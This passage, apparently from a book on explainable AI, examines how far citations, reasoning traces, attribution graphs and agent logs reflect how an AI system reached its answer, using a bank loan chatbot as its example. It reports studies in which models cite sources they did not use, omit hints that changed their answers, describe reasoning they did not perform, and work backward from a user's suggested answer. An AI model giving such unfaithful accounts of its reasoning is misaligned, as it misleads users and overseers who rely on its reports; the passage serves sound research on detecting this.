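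For the forest, the bank has all 200,000 past loans but can't show them to the applicant, because they are other people's financial records. A developer, or an auditor with access, could check the most influential loans for mistakes, such as a repaid loan recorded as a default, and follow that record's provenance to find where the mistake began. The applicant could get only a description of the group, for example that most of the influential loans were more than ten years old, and would have to rely on the bank or the auditor for its accuracy.

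## Tracing an explanation to cited documents

A loan officer who asks the bank's chatbot about a loan refusal can open the documents that the answer cites. Citations are the easiest trace links to follow, because checking one only requires reading the cited document.

### How a chatbot retrieves and cites

Most chatbots that cite documents use retrieval-augmented generation (RAG). At a bank, for example, developers split the lending policy, credit reports and regulators' guidance into passages of around a hundred words and index them for search. When a loan officer asks a question, a search program picks the few passages that match it best and adds them, numbered, to the model's input. The model then writes an answer, with instructions to put a passage's number after each sentence. Nothing in this procedure forces the model to use the passages rather than what it learned in training.

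In a different design, the model writes the whole answer without citations, and a program then searches for a matching passage to cite for each sentence. *Correctness is not Faithfulness in RAG Attributions* (Wallat, Heuss and colleagues, 2024) calls such citations unfaithful by design, because the search plays no part in producing the answer. A matching passage can support a sentence, but like a match in the training text, it doesn't show where the sentence came from.

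When a model cites as it writes, its citations can reflect the sources it used but are not guaranteed to. Answering and citing may still be partly separate steps. Cohere's Command R+, a model trained for RAG, first predicts which passages are relevant and which to cite, then writes an answer without citations, and then writes one with them. In tests of *VeriCite* (2025), a method that checks statements against their evidence, removing the check made the citations much worse but hardly changed how many answers were correct.

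### Citation recall and precision

Citation recall and citation precision measure how well citations support an answer as a whole. Recall is the share of statements that their citations fully support, and precision is the share of citations that contribute support.

Suppose the chatbot gives the officer five statements with six citations:

| Statement | Cited passages | Fully supported? | Useful citations |
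|---|---|---|---|
| The bank refuses applicants whose estimated risk is above 25 percent | Lending policy, paragraph 4; a staff newsletter about the policy | Yes, by the policy | 1 of 2 |
| This applicant's estimate was 31 percent | Scoring record | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The applicant owes 24,000 dollars | Credit report | Yes | 1 of 1 |
| The applicant can get a free copy of the report within 60 days | Refusal notice | Yes | 1 of 1 |
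| A branch manager can overrule the refusal | Lending policy, paragraph 9, on complaints | No | 0 of 1 |

citation recall = 4 ÷ 5 = 0.80

citation precision = 4 ÷ 6 = 0.67

Every statement has a citation, so coverage is complete even though one statement lacks support. Removing the newsletter would raise precision to 0.80 and leave recall unchanged. Removing the last statement and its citation would raise recall to 1, so a chatbot can improve its score by leaving out unsupported statements.

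Both measures also give every item the same weight. Wallat and colleagues describe an answer to a question about how long a character in the novel *The Choice* was in a coma. The answer cited several passages for the words "novel" and "the choice" but none for "three months", the information the user wanted.

### How often citations fail

AI systems sometimes cite web addresses that do not open. In *Detecting and Correcting Reference Hallucinations in Commercial LLMs and Deep Research Agents*, Rao, Wong and Callison-Burch (2026) tested the addresses that ten systems from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic cited in answers to research questions. Depending on the system, 5 to 18 percent did not open, and 3 to 13 percent also had no copy in the Wayback Machine, an archive of old web pages. The researchers count this second group as invented, though some may be real pages that the archive missed.

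The systems date from 2024 and 2025. Dead links in their citations are fairly easy to fix. Rao and colleagues gave three models a program that tests URLs and let them correct their own citations. The share of links confirmed dead then fell from 5–16 percent to below 1 percent, although the program could not classify another 10–20 percent of the URLs.

Invented references also appear in published research. According to *Detecting Hallucinated and Suspicious Citations* (2026), a study in *The Lancet* found that one in 2,828 biomedical papers contained a fabricated reference in 2023, compared with one in 277 in early 2026.

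A citation can point to a real document that is the wrong one. *OpenBioRQ* (2026) checked 4,863 identifiers that AI agents cited in answers to biomedical questions and found that only about 35 were invented. But some of the real identifiers belonged to the wrong paper, so checking only whether they existed would have made the citations look almost entirely correct.

Models are better at citing relevant pages than at citing pages that support their statements. *Cited but Not Verified* (Onweller, Lumer and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on questions that required web research. For the 11 commercial models, at least 94 percent of links worked and at least 80 percent led to a page on the right topic. But the page supported the statement in only 39 to 77 percent of cases.

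Those figures may be too harsh. A language model judged the citations and failed any whose support was uncertain. The researchers also applied a citation at the end of a passage to all the uncited sentences before it, so a source cited for one sentence might have had to support a whole paragraph.

Onweller and colleagues also varied how many tool calls two of the models could make when searching. When the limit rose from 2 to 150, the share of supported statements fell from 79 to 17 percent for GPT-5.4 and from 80 to 58 percent for Claude Opus 4.6, while the links remained on topic. The researchers suspect that the models had too much material to combine accurately. Longer searches may also have produced more specific statements, which are harder to support.

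In *Who is the Agent to Blame?*, Hirsch, Wan and colleagues (2026) measured recall in three open-source research systems, in which several models exchange notes before one of them assembles a report. A judging model first excluded statements that needed no citation. On 20 tasks, the systems had a recall of 59, 29 and 7 percent. On a larger set of 50 tasks, the best of them, Nvidia's AI-Q, had a recall of 64.5 percent and a precision of 87.6 percent. Most of its citations were useful, but more than a third of the statements that needed support were not fully supported.

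They also traced each error to the model that introduced it. In AI-Q, 85 percent of the errors in the final reports came from the model that assembled them. About 30 percent of that model's errors were statements that its input did not support. In the rest, the input contained the evidence, but the citation was missing or incomplete, or the evidence had never had a source. Telling the model not to use uncited information raised recall to about 70 percent. Another system, MS-Agent, sometimes cited one of its own internal notes, which readers cannot open, instead of a source document.

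### Support without influence

The refusal notice fully supports the chatbot's fourth statement, about the free copy of the credit report. But the 60-day period is a general US rule that a language model could easily have learned in training, so the chatbot might have written the same sentence without the notice.

If the rule changed to 90 days and the bank updated its notice, it would matter where the sentence came from, because a model answering from memory could still write "60 days" and cite the new notice.

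Wallat and colleagues call a citation faithful if the cited passage was retrieved, supports the statement and causally influenced it. They call a citation post-rationalised if the model answers from memory and then finds a passage that seems to agree.

Wallat and colleagues tested for post-rationalisation by having Command R+ answer questions from Wikipedia passages. They then copied a short phrase from each answer into a different passage and asked again. They reasoned that a model citing what it had used would ignore the added phrase. Command R+ cited the altered passage in 12 percent of cases when that passage was random, 57 percent when the model had marked it as relevant but not cited it, and 55 percent when the model had cited it for something else.

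*Attributable Post-Rationalization in RAG Citations* (Khan and Bhuyan, 2026) repeated the test on Qwen2.5-7B, a small open model. In one case the model correctly named Heath Ledger as the Joker in a Batman film and cited an article about Ledger. The researchers then added four words of its answer to the plot summary of a Batman television episode. The model gave the same answer but cited the plot summary, although the Ledger article was still in its input.

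They also added a control, the same input without the planted words. The planted words moved 14 and 15 percent of citations on two sets of Wikipedia questions, 9 percent on a third and 3 percent on a set of web texts. The control also casts doubt on the earlier figure of 55 percent, because a model that has already cited a passage for something else will cite it again when nothing changes. Some of those citations may therefore have been unrelated to the planted phrase.

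Developers had trained three versions of the model further, rewarding correct final answers. None did better than the original, and one did slightly worse on the web texts. Khan and Bhuyan point out that these rewards did not depend on whether a citation was honest.

They accept that their results can be read another way. The altered passage does contain the planted words, so a model that cites it may just be following an instruction to cite the passages. The test also shows how a model chooses its citations but not where it gets its answers, so Qwen may have taken Ledger's name from the right article and then cited the wrong text.

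Van Dort and Heuss (2026) argue in *How Do LLMs Cite?* that a model's inputs and outputs aren't enough to tell whether a citation is faithful, so they examined the internal components that make Llama-3.1-8B produce a citation. According to a later paper, *Cited but Unused* (Abbas, Zia and Windridge, 2026), Van Dort and Heuss found that the model chooses citations by shallow rules, in a process that runs alongside the writing of the answer.

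### Changing what the passage says

Abbas and colleagues tested more directly where a model's answers come from. They replaced a number or date throughout the retrieved passages and asked the question again. The model used the passages if it gave the false value, and its memory if it repeated the original one.

When the passages dated the first iPhone to 1967, Qwen2.5-7B answered 1967. But when they dated the start of the Seljuk Empire to 1866, the model gave the correct year, 1037, and cited two of the passages that contradicted its answer.

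Six models with 0.5 to 15 billion parameters each drew between 1.2 and 15.7 percent of the values from memory. Within the Qwen family, the share was lowest in the smallest model and highest in the largest. The four larger models still gave a citation for 89 to 100 percent of the answers they drew from memory.

The rates depend on how implausible the false value is. Qwen2.5-7B took 4.6 percent of the values from memory when the researchers moved dates by two to five years, and 16.3 percent when they moved them by more than a century. Rejecting an absurd date is reasonable, so the lower figure is a better guide to ordinary use. An earlier version of the experiment left the true value in some passages' titles, and correcting this roughly halved the measured rates.

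However, the test only covers cases where the passage conflicts with the model's memory. In 220 cases, Qwen2.5-7B could supply the value without any passages, and in 191 of those it still followed the altered passage. Passages can evidently override memory, but we can't infer from this which one the model relies on when they agree, since either may be enough to produce the answer.

Abbas and colleagues also tried to identify the answers given from memory, using four programs that check whether a passage supports a statement. The programs did little better than chance. The researchers attribute this to models choosing passages that agree with their answers from memory. That explains ordinary use well but doesn't fit their own experiment, where the altered passages contradicted the answers from memory. A competent checker should have noticed the contradiction, so the result is partly evidence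 that the checkers were weak.

The bank could run the same test on its chatbot. A developer would change "60 days" to "75 days" in copies of the refusal notice and any other retrieved passage that gives the figure, then ask the question again. An answer of "60 days" would show that the model had not relied on the notice it cited.

### Removing evidence, and the CIRR study

Removing a passage is simpler than rewriting it, but the result is harder to interpret. If another passage contains the same fact, or the model has memorized it, the answer may stay the same even though the model had originally used the removed passage. Abbas and colleagues found that the effect of removing a passage poorly predicted whether an answer came from memory, scoring between 0.54 and 0.67 on a scale where 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect.

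*ProvenAI* (2026) describes a model that was asked whether two people had the same nationality. The model answered correctly and cited exactly the right documents. Removing one of the cited documents had little effect, but removing any one of seven uncited documents changed the answer or its citations.

Deleting any text disturbs the input, so a removal test needs a control. *Answer Presence Drives RAG Rewriting Gains* (2026) reports that deleting the correct answer from the retrieved text lowered models' scores by 37 to 65 points, while deleting other text of the same length, as a control, lowered them by no more than 13.

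Sun (2025) uses the removal of evidence to train and evaluate CIRR, a system that recommends products and films. CIRR retrieves evidence, such as a customer's past purchases and a product's features, and a language model cites it in the explanation. In one example, CIRR recommended a lens adapter to a customer who had bought a Canon camera. The explanation cited a record that the adapter fits that camera. Removing the record lowered the recommendation's score by 0.31.

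Sun's measure of faithfulness is the drop in F1, here a score for how well explanation and recommendation fit together, after the key piece of evidence is gone. The drop was 0.82 for CIRR and 0.65 for an ordinary RAG recommender, a relative improvement of 26 percent. During training, CIRR had received a penalty for ignoring its evidence:

penalty = max(0, 0.2 − (score with all evidence − score without the key item))

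The penalty is zero only if removing the key item lowers the recommendation's score by at least 0.2. CIRR therefore did well on a test that closely resembles its training objective. This isn't necessarily a flaw, since the training may have made the recommendations truly depend on the evidence. But a large drop in score shows only that an item mattered, and the explanation could still misdescribe how it mattered. CIRR also uses attention weights to pick the key item, and Sun concedes that more principled methods are needed.

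Sun also reports "evidence coverage" of 87 percent. This is the share of retrieved items that the explanation cites, not citation recall, as the name might suggest. An explanation that cited all 20 retrieved items would score 100 percent even if none of them supported its claims.

### Exact quotations in automated job interviews

Some systems quote a source word for word, so a program can check whether the quotation is genuine. *When AI Should Not Decide* (Alsayed, 2026) tested this kind of check on automated job interviews.

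In the final test, a language model assessed 216 written interview answers against three criteria each, for a total of 648 assessments. For each criterion, it decided whether the answer contained evidence of the skill, evidence of poor practice or too little evidence to tell, and it quoted the words on which it based its judgement. A program then searched the candidate's answer for the quotation.

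The system rejected a candidate if at least one criterion had verified evidence of poor practice. It advanced a candidate if all three criteria had verified evidence of skill. Otherwise, it made no recommendation. Alsayed compared the recommendations with reference decisions and with the recommendations of a similar system that had no quotation check.

The program flagged only six of the 648 assessments.

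| Round | Quotation check | Recommendations | Disagreements with the reference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Final test | No | 200 | 9 (4.5 percent) |
| Final test | Yes | 195 | 8 (4.1 percent) |
| Earlier validation | No | 198 | 26 (13.1 percent) |
| Earlier validation | Yes | 192 | 26 (13.5 percent) |

In the final test, disagreements fell from nine to eight, but the system also made five fewer recommendations. Dropping five at random would have removed at least one disagreement about one time in five. The version with the check also used different decision rules, so even this small improvement may not be due to the check. There was no improvement in the earlier round.

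A disagreement is not necessarily a mistake. A language model wrote the interview answers, and models from the same family helped prepare most of the reference decisions.

Nearly all the quotations were genuine, so the check had few false ones to detect. Alsayed points out that an authentic quotation can still be irrelevant, ambiguous or insufficient. Suppose a criterion asks whether a candidate would find the cause of duplicate orders before trying to fix them, and the model quotes "I have dealt with duplicate orders many times". The candidate wrote those words, but they don't describe any investigation. In the final test, seven of the nine disagreements that occurred without the check concerned answers designed to contain too little evidence.

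A quotation check would also have passed the chatbot's claim that a branch manager can overrule a refusal, if the chatbot had quoted "the branch manager reviews every complaint" from paragraph 9 of the lending policy. The sentence is in the policy, but reviewing a complaint is not the same as overruling a refusal. The officer has to compare the meaning of the claim with the meaning of the quotation to notice the difference.

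## Tracing an explanation to the system's reasoning

A genuine quotation shows the loan officer what a chatbot read, but not how it got from that text to its answer. MYCIN, a program from the 1970s that advised doctors on treating infections, could display every step of its reasoning. Members of its team found that even a complete record of the steps left out much of what people wanted to know.

### MYCIN's complete trace

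MYCIN was an early expert system whose rules came from medical specialists. Under one rule, an organism that is round and "gram-negative" (a laboratory stain result) is *Neisseria* with a certainty of 0.8. *Methods for Generating Explanations* (Scott, Clancey and colleagues, 1977) describes how the program turned such rules into explanations. All the rules used the same 60 components, each with an English template, so MYCIN could translate any rule into a sentence. As it ran, it also built a "history tree" of its goals, the rules it tried for each goal, and whether each rule succeeded.

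Suppose MYCIN asks whether a patient caught an infection in hospital. If the doctor types WHY, MYCIN explains that the answer will help determine the organism's category and shows the rule that uses it. A second WHY moves up to the next goal, which is to identify the organism. HOW moves down to the rules and answers behind a conclusion. If the doctor asks how MYCIN established that the organism can live with or without oxygen, it displays rule 027. If the doctor asks how it got the result of the stain, it replies "You said so" and gives the number of the question.

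MYCIN's explanations do very well on the four tests of traceability. Each statement has a link, the doctor can open it, the target supports the statement, and the rule on the screen is the one that produced the conclusion. The bank could not provide explanations like these for its forest.

### What the rules left out

Another of MYCIN's rules forbids the antibiotic tetracycline for children under eight. *Extensions to Rules for Explanation and Tutoring* (Clancey, 1983) points out that the rule omits the reason, which is that the drug settles in growing bones and permanently blackens the teeth. MYCIN didn't need the reason to give correct advice. But a doctor with a seriously ill young patient and no other drug available would need it to decide whether to take the risk, and MYCIN could only repeat the rule.

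*Explanation in Human-AI Systems* (2019), a review of the field's history, gives a similar example. If a patient with an infection lives in California's San Joaquin Valley, MYCIN considers a fungus as a possible cause, but its rules don't include the reason for linking the valley to the fungus.

There was sometimes no medical reason for the order of MYCIN's questions. Clancey notes that the system tried the rules for each goal in numerical order, which was the order in which people had entered them. It might therefore ask about alcoholism before steroids because rule 535 comes before rule 543. An explanation that cited this numbering would be faithful to the system's reasoning but of no use to a doctor.

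In 1988, Johanna Moore and William Swartout used the phrase "recap as explanation myth" for the belief that replaying a system's steps is enough to explain its reasoning. *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* reports that the replayed text could be true but not what the user wanted to know, or not even comprehensible. Moore and Swartout wanted explanation to be a dialogue that took account of the user's background and follow-up questions.

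The same review mentions that a MYCIN consultation took 20 minutes and that hospital wards had no computer terminals, so the system's limited use shouldn't be blamed on its explanations. Clancey's experience is better evidence for the myth. He tried to teach medical students with MYCIN's rules and was surprised by how little its explanations helped them. He also found that physicians often couldn't say why a rule they followed was correct, so in some cases there may have been no reason to record.

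### How XPLAIN recorded the reasons

Swartout had already built a system that could give reasons for its rules, described in *Explaining and Justifying Expert Consulting Programs* (1981). The work started from a program that advised doctors on doses of digitalis, a heart drug that is poisonous even slightly above the right dose. The program explained itself by translating its code. To explain how it dealt with calcium, it reported that if the level was above 10, it set the "factor of reduction" to 0.75 and added high calcium to a list. Some of these steps were bookkeeping that would baffle a doctor. When medical staff tried the program in 1979, one of them asked why it was reducing the dose temporarily, and the program could not answer.

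Swartout's diagnosis was that the programmers had used medical knowledge to write the program and then left it out of the code, much as a recipe lists baking powder without saying what it is for. His solution, XPLAIN, had a computer write the advice program and keep a record of how it did so. XPLAIN started from two sources:

- The domain model contains medical facts. For example, low potassium makes parts of the heart more likely to set their own rhythm, which can lead to a dangerous irregular heartbeat. Too much digitalis has the same effect.
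- Domain principles are general strategies. One of them covers any finding that causes a danger which the drug also causes. If the patient has that finding, give less of the drug.

XPLAIN searches the domain model for facts that fit the principle. Low potassium and high calcium both fit, so XPLAIN writes a separate piece of code for each and records the principle and facts it used. When a doctor asks why the program is asking for the potassium level, XPLAIN looks up that record. It replies that it is anticipating digitalis poisoning, describes the effect that low potassium and digitalis share, and says it will reduce the dose if potassium is low. If the doctor then asks about calcium, XPLAIN gives a shorter reply that points out the similarity to the potassium case.

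Each sentence of the reply has a trace link to a goal, fact or principle that actually determined the code. The chain ends at the domain model, where someone entered the effect of low potassium. A reference to a medical study could extend the chain, although *Explanation in Human-AI Systems* points out that nobody fully understands why some treatments work.

The bank could do the same for its lending policy by recording why it chose a 25 percent limit. It could not do so for the forest, because no programmer decided how much debt should count, so there was no programmer's reasoning for XPLAIN's method to preserve.

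### A reasoning trace is generated text

Many language models write out intermediate steps before they answer, in ordinary language and with reasons, which seems to offer what MYCIN's users lacked. Researchers call this text a chain of thought or reasoning trace, and some present it as a way to make a model interpretable. *CoT Is Not Explainability* (2025) found this claim in 16 of the 42 papers on medical AI that it examined, and in 17 of the 27 on autonomous systems.

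MYCIN's software added a rule to its history tree because it had tried that rule. A language model instead produces its reasoning trace one token at a time, by running the text so far through its layers and choosing a likely continuation. It writes "the debts are high, so the risk is high" the same way it writes its answer or any other text. No part of the system records what happened in the layers and translates it into words.

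The trace can still affect the answer, because each token becomes part of the input for the next. In *Measuring Faithfulness in Chain-of-Thought Reasoning*, Lanham, Chen and colleagues (2023) tested this by cutting traces short, inserting mistakes and rewording them. If the answer stays the same when half the trace is gone, the model probably didn't need that half. The effect varied considerably from task to task. A trace can therefore influence the answer, but it isn't a reliable record of how the model reached it, and a more readable display doesn't make it one.

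### Testing whether models mention a hint

Researchers have no readable record of a model's actual reasoning to compare with a trace, but they can plant an influence and see whether the trace mentions it. In 2023, Turpin and colleagues added biasing features to questions, for example by arranging the sample questions so that the right answer was always in the same position. *The Case for CoT Unfaithfulness Is Overstated*, an essay critical of how others have used the result, confirms the basic finding that the features changed models' answers without appearing in their written reasoning.

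Anthropic applied the idea to reasoning models, which developers train specially to write long traces, in *Reasoning Models Don't Always Say What They Think* (2025). The researchers asked a model a multiple-choice question, then asked it again with a hint pointing to a different answer. There were six kinds of hint. In one, the user remarks that they think the answer is C. In another, a tag in the question's formatting contains the supposed answer, and in a third, the model appears to have gained unauthorized access to it. If the model switches to the hinted answer, the hint presumably influenced it, so a faithful trace should say so:

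faithfulness rate = switches whose trace acknowledges the hint ÷ all switches to the hinted answer

If a model switches its answer after a hint on 40 questions and acknowledges the hint in 10 of them, its acknowledgment rate is 25 percent. *Lie to Me* (Young, 2026) reports that rate for Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 39 percent for DeepSeek-R1. The researchers also corrected for switches expected by chance. The traces that left out the hint tended to be longer than the others, so lack of space was not the reason for the omission.

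Other researchers have tested DeepSeek-R1 in similar ways, with quite different results.

| Study | DeepSeek-R1 | Other models |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic (2025) | 39 percent | Claude 3.7 Sonnet, 25 percent |
| Chua and Evans | 59 percent | DeepSeek's ordinary model, 7 percent |
| Young | 75 percent | Eleven others, from 40 to 90 percent |

The second row comes from *Are DeepSeek R1 And Other Reasoning Models More Faithful?* (Chua and Evans, 2025), which found that reasoning models described the cues that influenced them far more reliably than non-reasoning models did.

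Young's experiment is much larger, with twelve models, 498 questions and 10,276 switched answers. On average, the traces acknowledged the hint in 70 percent of cases, but the rate depended strongly on the type of hint. It was 79 percent for hints framed as stolen information and only 36 percent for those framed as the model's own answer from an earlier conversation. The rate was almost unrelated to model size.

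Young suggests three reasons for DeepSeek-R1's higher score: more explicit hints, possible updates to the model, and a more generous judge. The judge is another language model that checks whether each trace acknowledges the hint. Young's two judging methods gave rates of 68 and 99 percent on the same Qwen3.5-27B traces. Any single rate should therefore come with a description of how the researchers judged the traces.

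### The newest measurements

Anthropic reported in its documentation for some later Claude models that the hint test had stopped working because the models hardly used the hints any more. *Hint-Based CoT Faithfulness Evals Still Mostly Work*, a 2026 replication from the safety organisation Redwood Research, tested thirty models and found that all of them still followed wrong hints, though the Claude models did so less than before. A person chose nearly all of the experiments, and an automated research system ran them.

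The replication also found that models acknowledged wrong hints in their traces more often than correct ones, with a median gap of 34 percentage points. Part of the gap arises because a model given a correct hint may work out the answer on its second attempt without relying on the hint, so it has nothing to acknowledge. When the researchers removed questions that a model sometimes got right without help, the gap shrank to 19 points but remained in every model. This would be a problem for loan officers, who have the least reason to examine a trace when its answer is right.

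As in Young's study, the choice of judge greatly affected the faithfulness scores. With Claude 3 Opus as the judge, DeepSeek-R1 scored close to Anthropic's original figure, but the more recent Claude Opus 4.8 rated the same traces as much more faithful. Nobody can tell which judge is right without a set of traces whose true causes are known.

Another problem is that the newest Claude models, and all the GPT and Gemini models in the replication, show users only a summary of the reasoning trace. The newest GPT models rarely acknowledged the hints they followed, but the summaries may have left out acknowledgements that were in the traces. A bank using one of these models sees only a summary of the model's account of its reasoning, and can't check that summary against the trace.

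Users who read only the answer see even less. Young searched for keywords related to the hints and found them in about 88 percent of the reasoning traces but only 29 percent of the final answers. For GPT-OSS-120B, an open model from OpenAI, the figures were 93 and 0 percent. A final answer is usually short and leaves out most of the reasoning, so these figures don't establish that models "systematically suppress" the acknowledgement, as Young concludes. Either way, the applicant would miss whatever the answer leaves out, because the bank would send the answer and keep the trace.

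### Are the traces unfaithful or just incomplete?

*Is Chain-of-Thought Really Not Explainability?* (2025) objects that a trace can omit a hint without being unfaithful. A model performs an enormous number of operations in parallel, so any verbal account has to leave most of them out. The trace may therefore be incomplete even if everything in it is true.

The point about the word "unfaithful" is fair, but the explanations in these experiments left out the factor that changed the answer. If the bank's letter listed three minor factors and omitted the one that turned an approval into a refusal, it would mislead the applicant even if all three had played some part. The length of Anthropic's unfaithful traces also suggests that the models had plenty of room to mention the omitted factor.

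Traces can also misrepresent a model's reasoning without planted hints. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) reports that models sometimes give contradictory answers to a pair of yes-or-no questions, with a plausible argument for each. If a model produces an argument that river A is longer than river B, and in another conversation produces one that B is longer than A, something other than the arguments is probably determining its answers.

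A stronger reply is that a model may need to write out its reasoning when a task is hard, in which case the trace would show how it did the task. The evaluation organisation METR argues in *CoT May Be Highly Informative Despite "Unfaithfulness"* (2025) that a trace is better understood as a scratchpad than as a story about the model's reasoning. Similarly, a person can add 2 and 3 without writing anything down, but has to write out the steps to multiply two long numbers, and those steps show how they did it.

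Dhoot and Hao (2026), in *CoT Monitoring Still Only Breaks on Simple Tasks*, tested this on eleven models, repeating earlier work on Google's Gemini. Some hints simply gave an answer. Others required a calculation, for example:

- Number the letters from A = 0, so that X is 23 and D is 3.
- The correct answer is (X + D) mod 4, the remainder after dividing by 4.
- 23 + 3 = 26, and 26 leaves a remainder of 2, so the hint points to C.

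Models often followed the simple hints without mentioning them. These hints raised the rate at which models chose the hinted wrong answer by 3 to 38 percentage points, depending on the model. Hints that required a calculation raised it by at most 5 points, and models that followed them wrote out the steps. Dhoot and Hao caution that the models may have been unable or unwilling to decode the harder hints, so the result is weak evidence of how honest their reasoning is in general.

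If the finding holds up, the bank can expect useful traces for some tasks but not others. A chatbot would probably need to write out the calculation to add up twelve loans in different currencies, and an officer could check it line by line. But it can judge that 24,000 dollars is a lot of debt for an income of 30,000 without writing anything down, so it may have reached that judgment before the trace began, perhaps because of something that doesn't appear in the trace.

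### Asking a model to explain itself

Instead of reading the trace, an officer can ask the chatbot afterwards why it gave an answer. Sarkar (2024), in *Large Language Models Cannot Explain Themselves*, argues that the reply is not an explanation in the sense normally used in explainable AI, because such an explanation has to draw on facts about how the model produced the output, such as its parameters, internal activity or training data. But when a user asks for an explanation, the model just runs again and predicts more text. If it has no access to facts about the first run, the new text can reflect them only by luck.

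Sarkar calls such replies "exoplanations", because they come from outside the process they seem to describe. Sarkar's example is the New York lawyers who submitted court cases that ChatGPT had invented. They had asked ChatGPT whether the cases were real, and it had answered that they were, with no better basis than it had for producing the cases in the first place.

The third step is open to doubt. When a typical language model continues a conversation, it uses both the words and the internal values it computed for the earlier text, including its own answer. Some information about how it produced that answer is therefore available to it. Whether the model uses this information when it explains itself is a question for experiments. Sarkar's conclusion that users shouldn't take these replies at face value doesn't depend on the answer, because a user can't tell an accurate self-description from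 a merely plausible one.

Sarkar thinks the replies can still be useful. A chatbot can give arguments for and against its answer, which may help the officer think it through, as long as it doesn't present them as the cause of the answer. If the model has written a spreadsheet formula, most users need to know what the formula does and aren't interested in how the model came up with it. Sarkar wants the chatbot to begin with a disclaimer that it can't explain its own behaviour.

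Sarkar is too generous to citations, though. The paper counts links to web sources as true explanations because they rely on something outside the model. But the experiments in which models attached citations to answers from memory show that a real link can still misrepresent where an answer came from.

### Following the computation with attribution graphs

An attribution graph is meant to recover some of the computation that a trace may leave out. Anthropic researchers presented the method in two March 2025 papers, *Circuit Tracing* (Ameisen, Lindsey et al.) and *On the Biology of a Large Language Model* (Lindsey, Gurnee et al.).

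The basic units inside a language model are hard to interpret because each takes part in many unrelated tasks. The researchers therefore trained a replacement for parts of the model, made of millions of "features" of which only a few are active at a time. Many features match something a person can name, such as "a number ending in 6". For a given prompt, a program finds the active features and calculates how much each one contributes to later ones:

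contribution = activity of the earlier feature × strength of its connection to the later feature

The features and their contributions form a graph that runs from the words of the prompt to the next output token. This graph includes the steps in between, while feature attribution methods such as SHAP link the output directly to the inputs. The program removes the weakest links, and a person groups and labels what remains.

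Lindsey and colleagues asked Claude 3.5 Haiku for 36 + 59, and it answered 95. The graph shows two parallel paths. One estimates the sum, combining a number near 36 with a number near 60 to get something around 92. The other uses only the last digits, 6 and 9, to determine that the sum ends in 5. The model combines the two results to get 95, the number near 92 that ends in 5.

When the researchers asked the model how it got the answer, it wrote that it had added 6 and 9 to make 15, carried the 1, and then added the tens. This is how schools teach addition, and it fully justifies the answer. But the graph contains no step in which the model carries a 1. The model seems to have learned to add in one way and to describe addition in another, as one would expect from Sarkar's argument.

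In another example, similar to the hint experiments, the researchers gave the model a problem involving the cosine of a large number, which it could not work out without a calculator, and mentioned that they had got 4. The model's written steps looked like an ordinary calculation that arrived at 4. According to the graph, the model had started from the 4 and chosen a value for the cosine that would lead there.

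These are selected examples. Lindsey and colleagues say that their graphs gave satisfying insight for about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and that even the successful ones captured only a small part of what the model was doing. There are several reasons:

- The replacement is imperfect. In *Circuit Tracing*, a version for a smaller model predicted the same next token as the original only about half the time. For each prompt, the method adds a correction for the difference, which appears in the graph as an error with no further explanation.
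- The method takes the model's attention as given. It shows what information moved from one word to another, but not why the model looked at that word. Later in 2025, *Tracing Attention Computation Through Feature Interactions* extended the graphs to cover some of this.
- Each graph explains the choice of one token, so a full sentence would need many graphs.
- Someone has to interpret the result, which can take hours even for a short prompt.

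An attribution graph is therefore a hypothesis about the model, which researchers can test by suppressing a feature in the original model and checking whether the output changes as the graph predicts. For example, suppressing the features for "ends in 5" should change the last digit of the answer.

None of this is practical yet for a bank that wants to explain a chatbot's answer to an officer. The method requires access to the model's internals, so the bank could not apply it to a closed model. An auditor with access might use it to investigate a few suspicious cases, though most graphs may not yield a clear result.

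### What an agent's log records

Another approach is to move some of the reasoning out of the model. Young mentions Faithful CoT, in which a language model translates a question into a computer program and ordinary software runs it. The software can log every step, as MYCIN did. The log doesn't show why the model translated the question as it did, and many questions can't be turned into programs.

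AI agents divide the work in a similar way. An agent is a language model that acts by calling tools, such as a search program or an email system. The model writes each request, and other software carries it out and returns the result. That software can record each call exactly because it doesn't depend on the model to report it.

Suppose the applicant complains that the credit file still lists a repaid loan of 6,000 dollars, and the bank has an agent review the case. The log might look like this:

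| Time | Tool call | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 10:02 | Fetch the credit report | Debt of 24,000 dollars |
| 10:03 | Run model version 7 with a debt of 18,000 dollars | 27 percent |
| 10:04 | Send a letter confirming the refusal | Sent |

An auditor can rely on these entries if every tool goes through the logging software and nobody can edit the log afterwards. The level of detail also matters, because if the agent may run any program, one logged command could start a hundred actions that the log doesn't record.

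The log doesn't record why the agent sent the letter. The obvious reason is that 27 percent is above the limit, and that may appear in the agent's reasoning trace. But the agent's instructions might also include closing complaints quickly, and it might have confirmed the refusal whatever the score. The trace has the same weaknesses here as in the hint experiments, and if the bank uses a closed model, the bank may have only a summary of the trace.

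The developer can test the stated reason by replaying the case from 10:03 with a different score. If the forest returns 22 percent and the agent still confirms the refusal, the score did not decide the outcome. Because a model's output can vary from run to run, the developer would have to repeat both versions several times and compare how often each ends in a refusal. This shows whether the score made a difference, but not how the agent weighed it against its other instructions.

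Explaining something the agent didn't do is even harder. The agent never asked the lender to confirm that the applicant had repaid the loan, so the log has no entry for that call. MYCIN could answer questions about what it hadn't done. In one of Clancey's examples, the user asks whether the program had considered steroids. Using its record of the consultation, MYCIN replies that rule 543 could have used that information, but that the patient was already known not to have received any. If asked why it didn't contact the lender, the agent would have to write a new answer, which the log could not confirm.

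## Does a traceable explanation give users well-founded trust?

However complete the records behind an answer are, they can't improve a loan officer's decisions unless the officer uses them. The claim that traceable explanations lead to well-founded trust is therefore partly a claim about how people behave. It has four premises:

1. Trace links let users check an output.
2. Users do check.
3. Checking separates right outputs from wrong ones.
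4. Users rely on the outputs that pass and not on those that fail.

If all four are true, the officer's trust is well founded, or calibrated. But if officers trust an answer more because it has links they never open, their trust has grown without becoming better founded.

### What users say they want

When asked, people usually say they want traceable explanations. Mihut, Pantea and colleagues (2026), in *Responsible Clinical AI in Dentistry*, surveyed 287 people in Romania, mostly dental professionals and lawyers. Of these, 87.8 percent said they would not trust an AI recommendation whose reasoning they could not verify, and the professions did not differ significantly on this.

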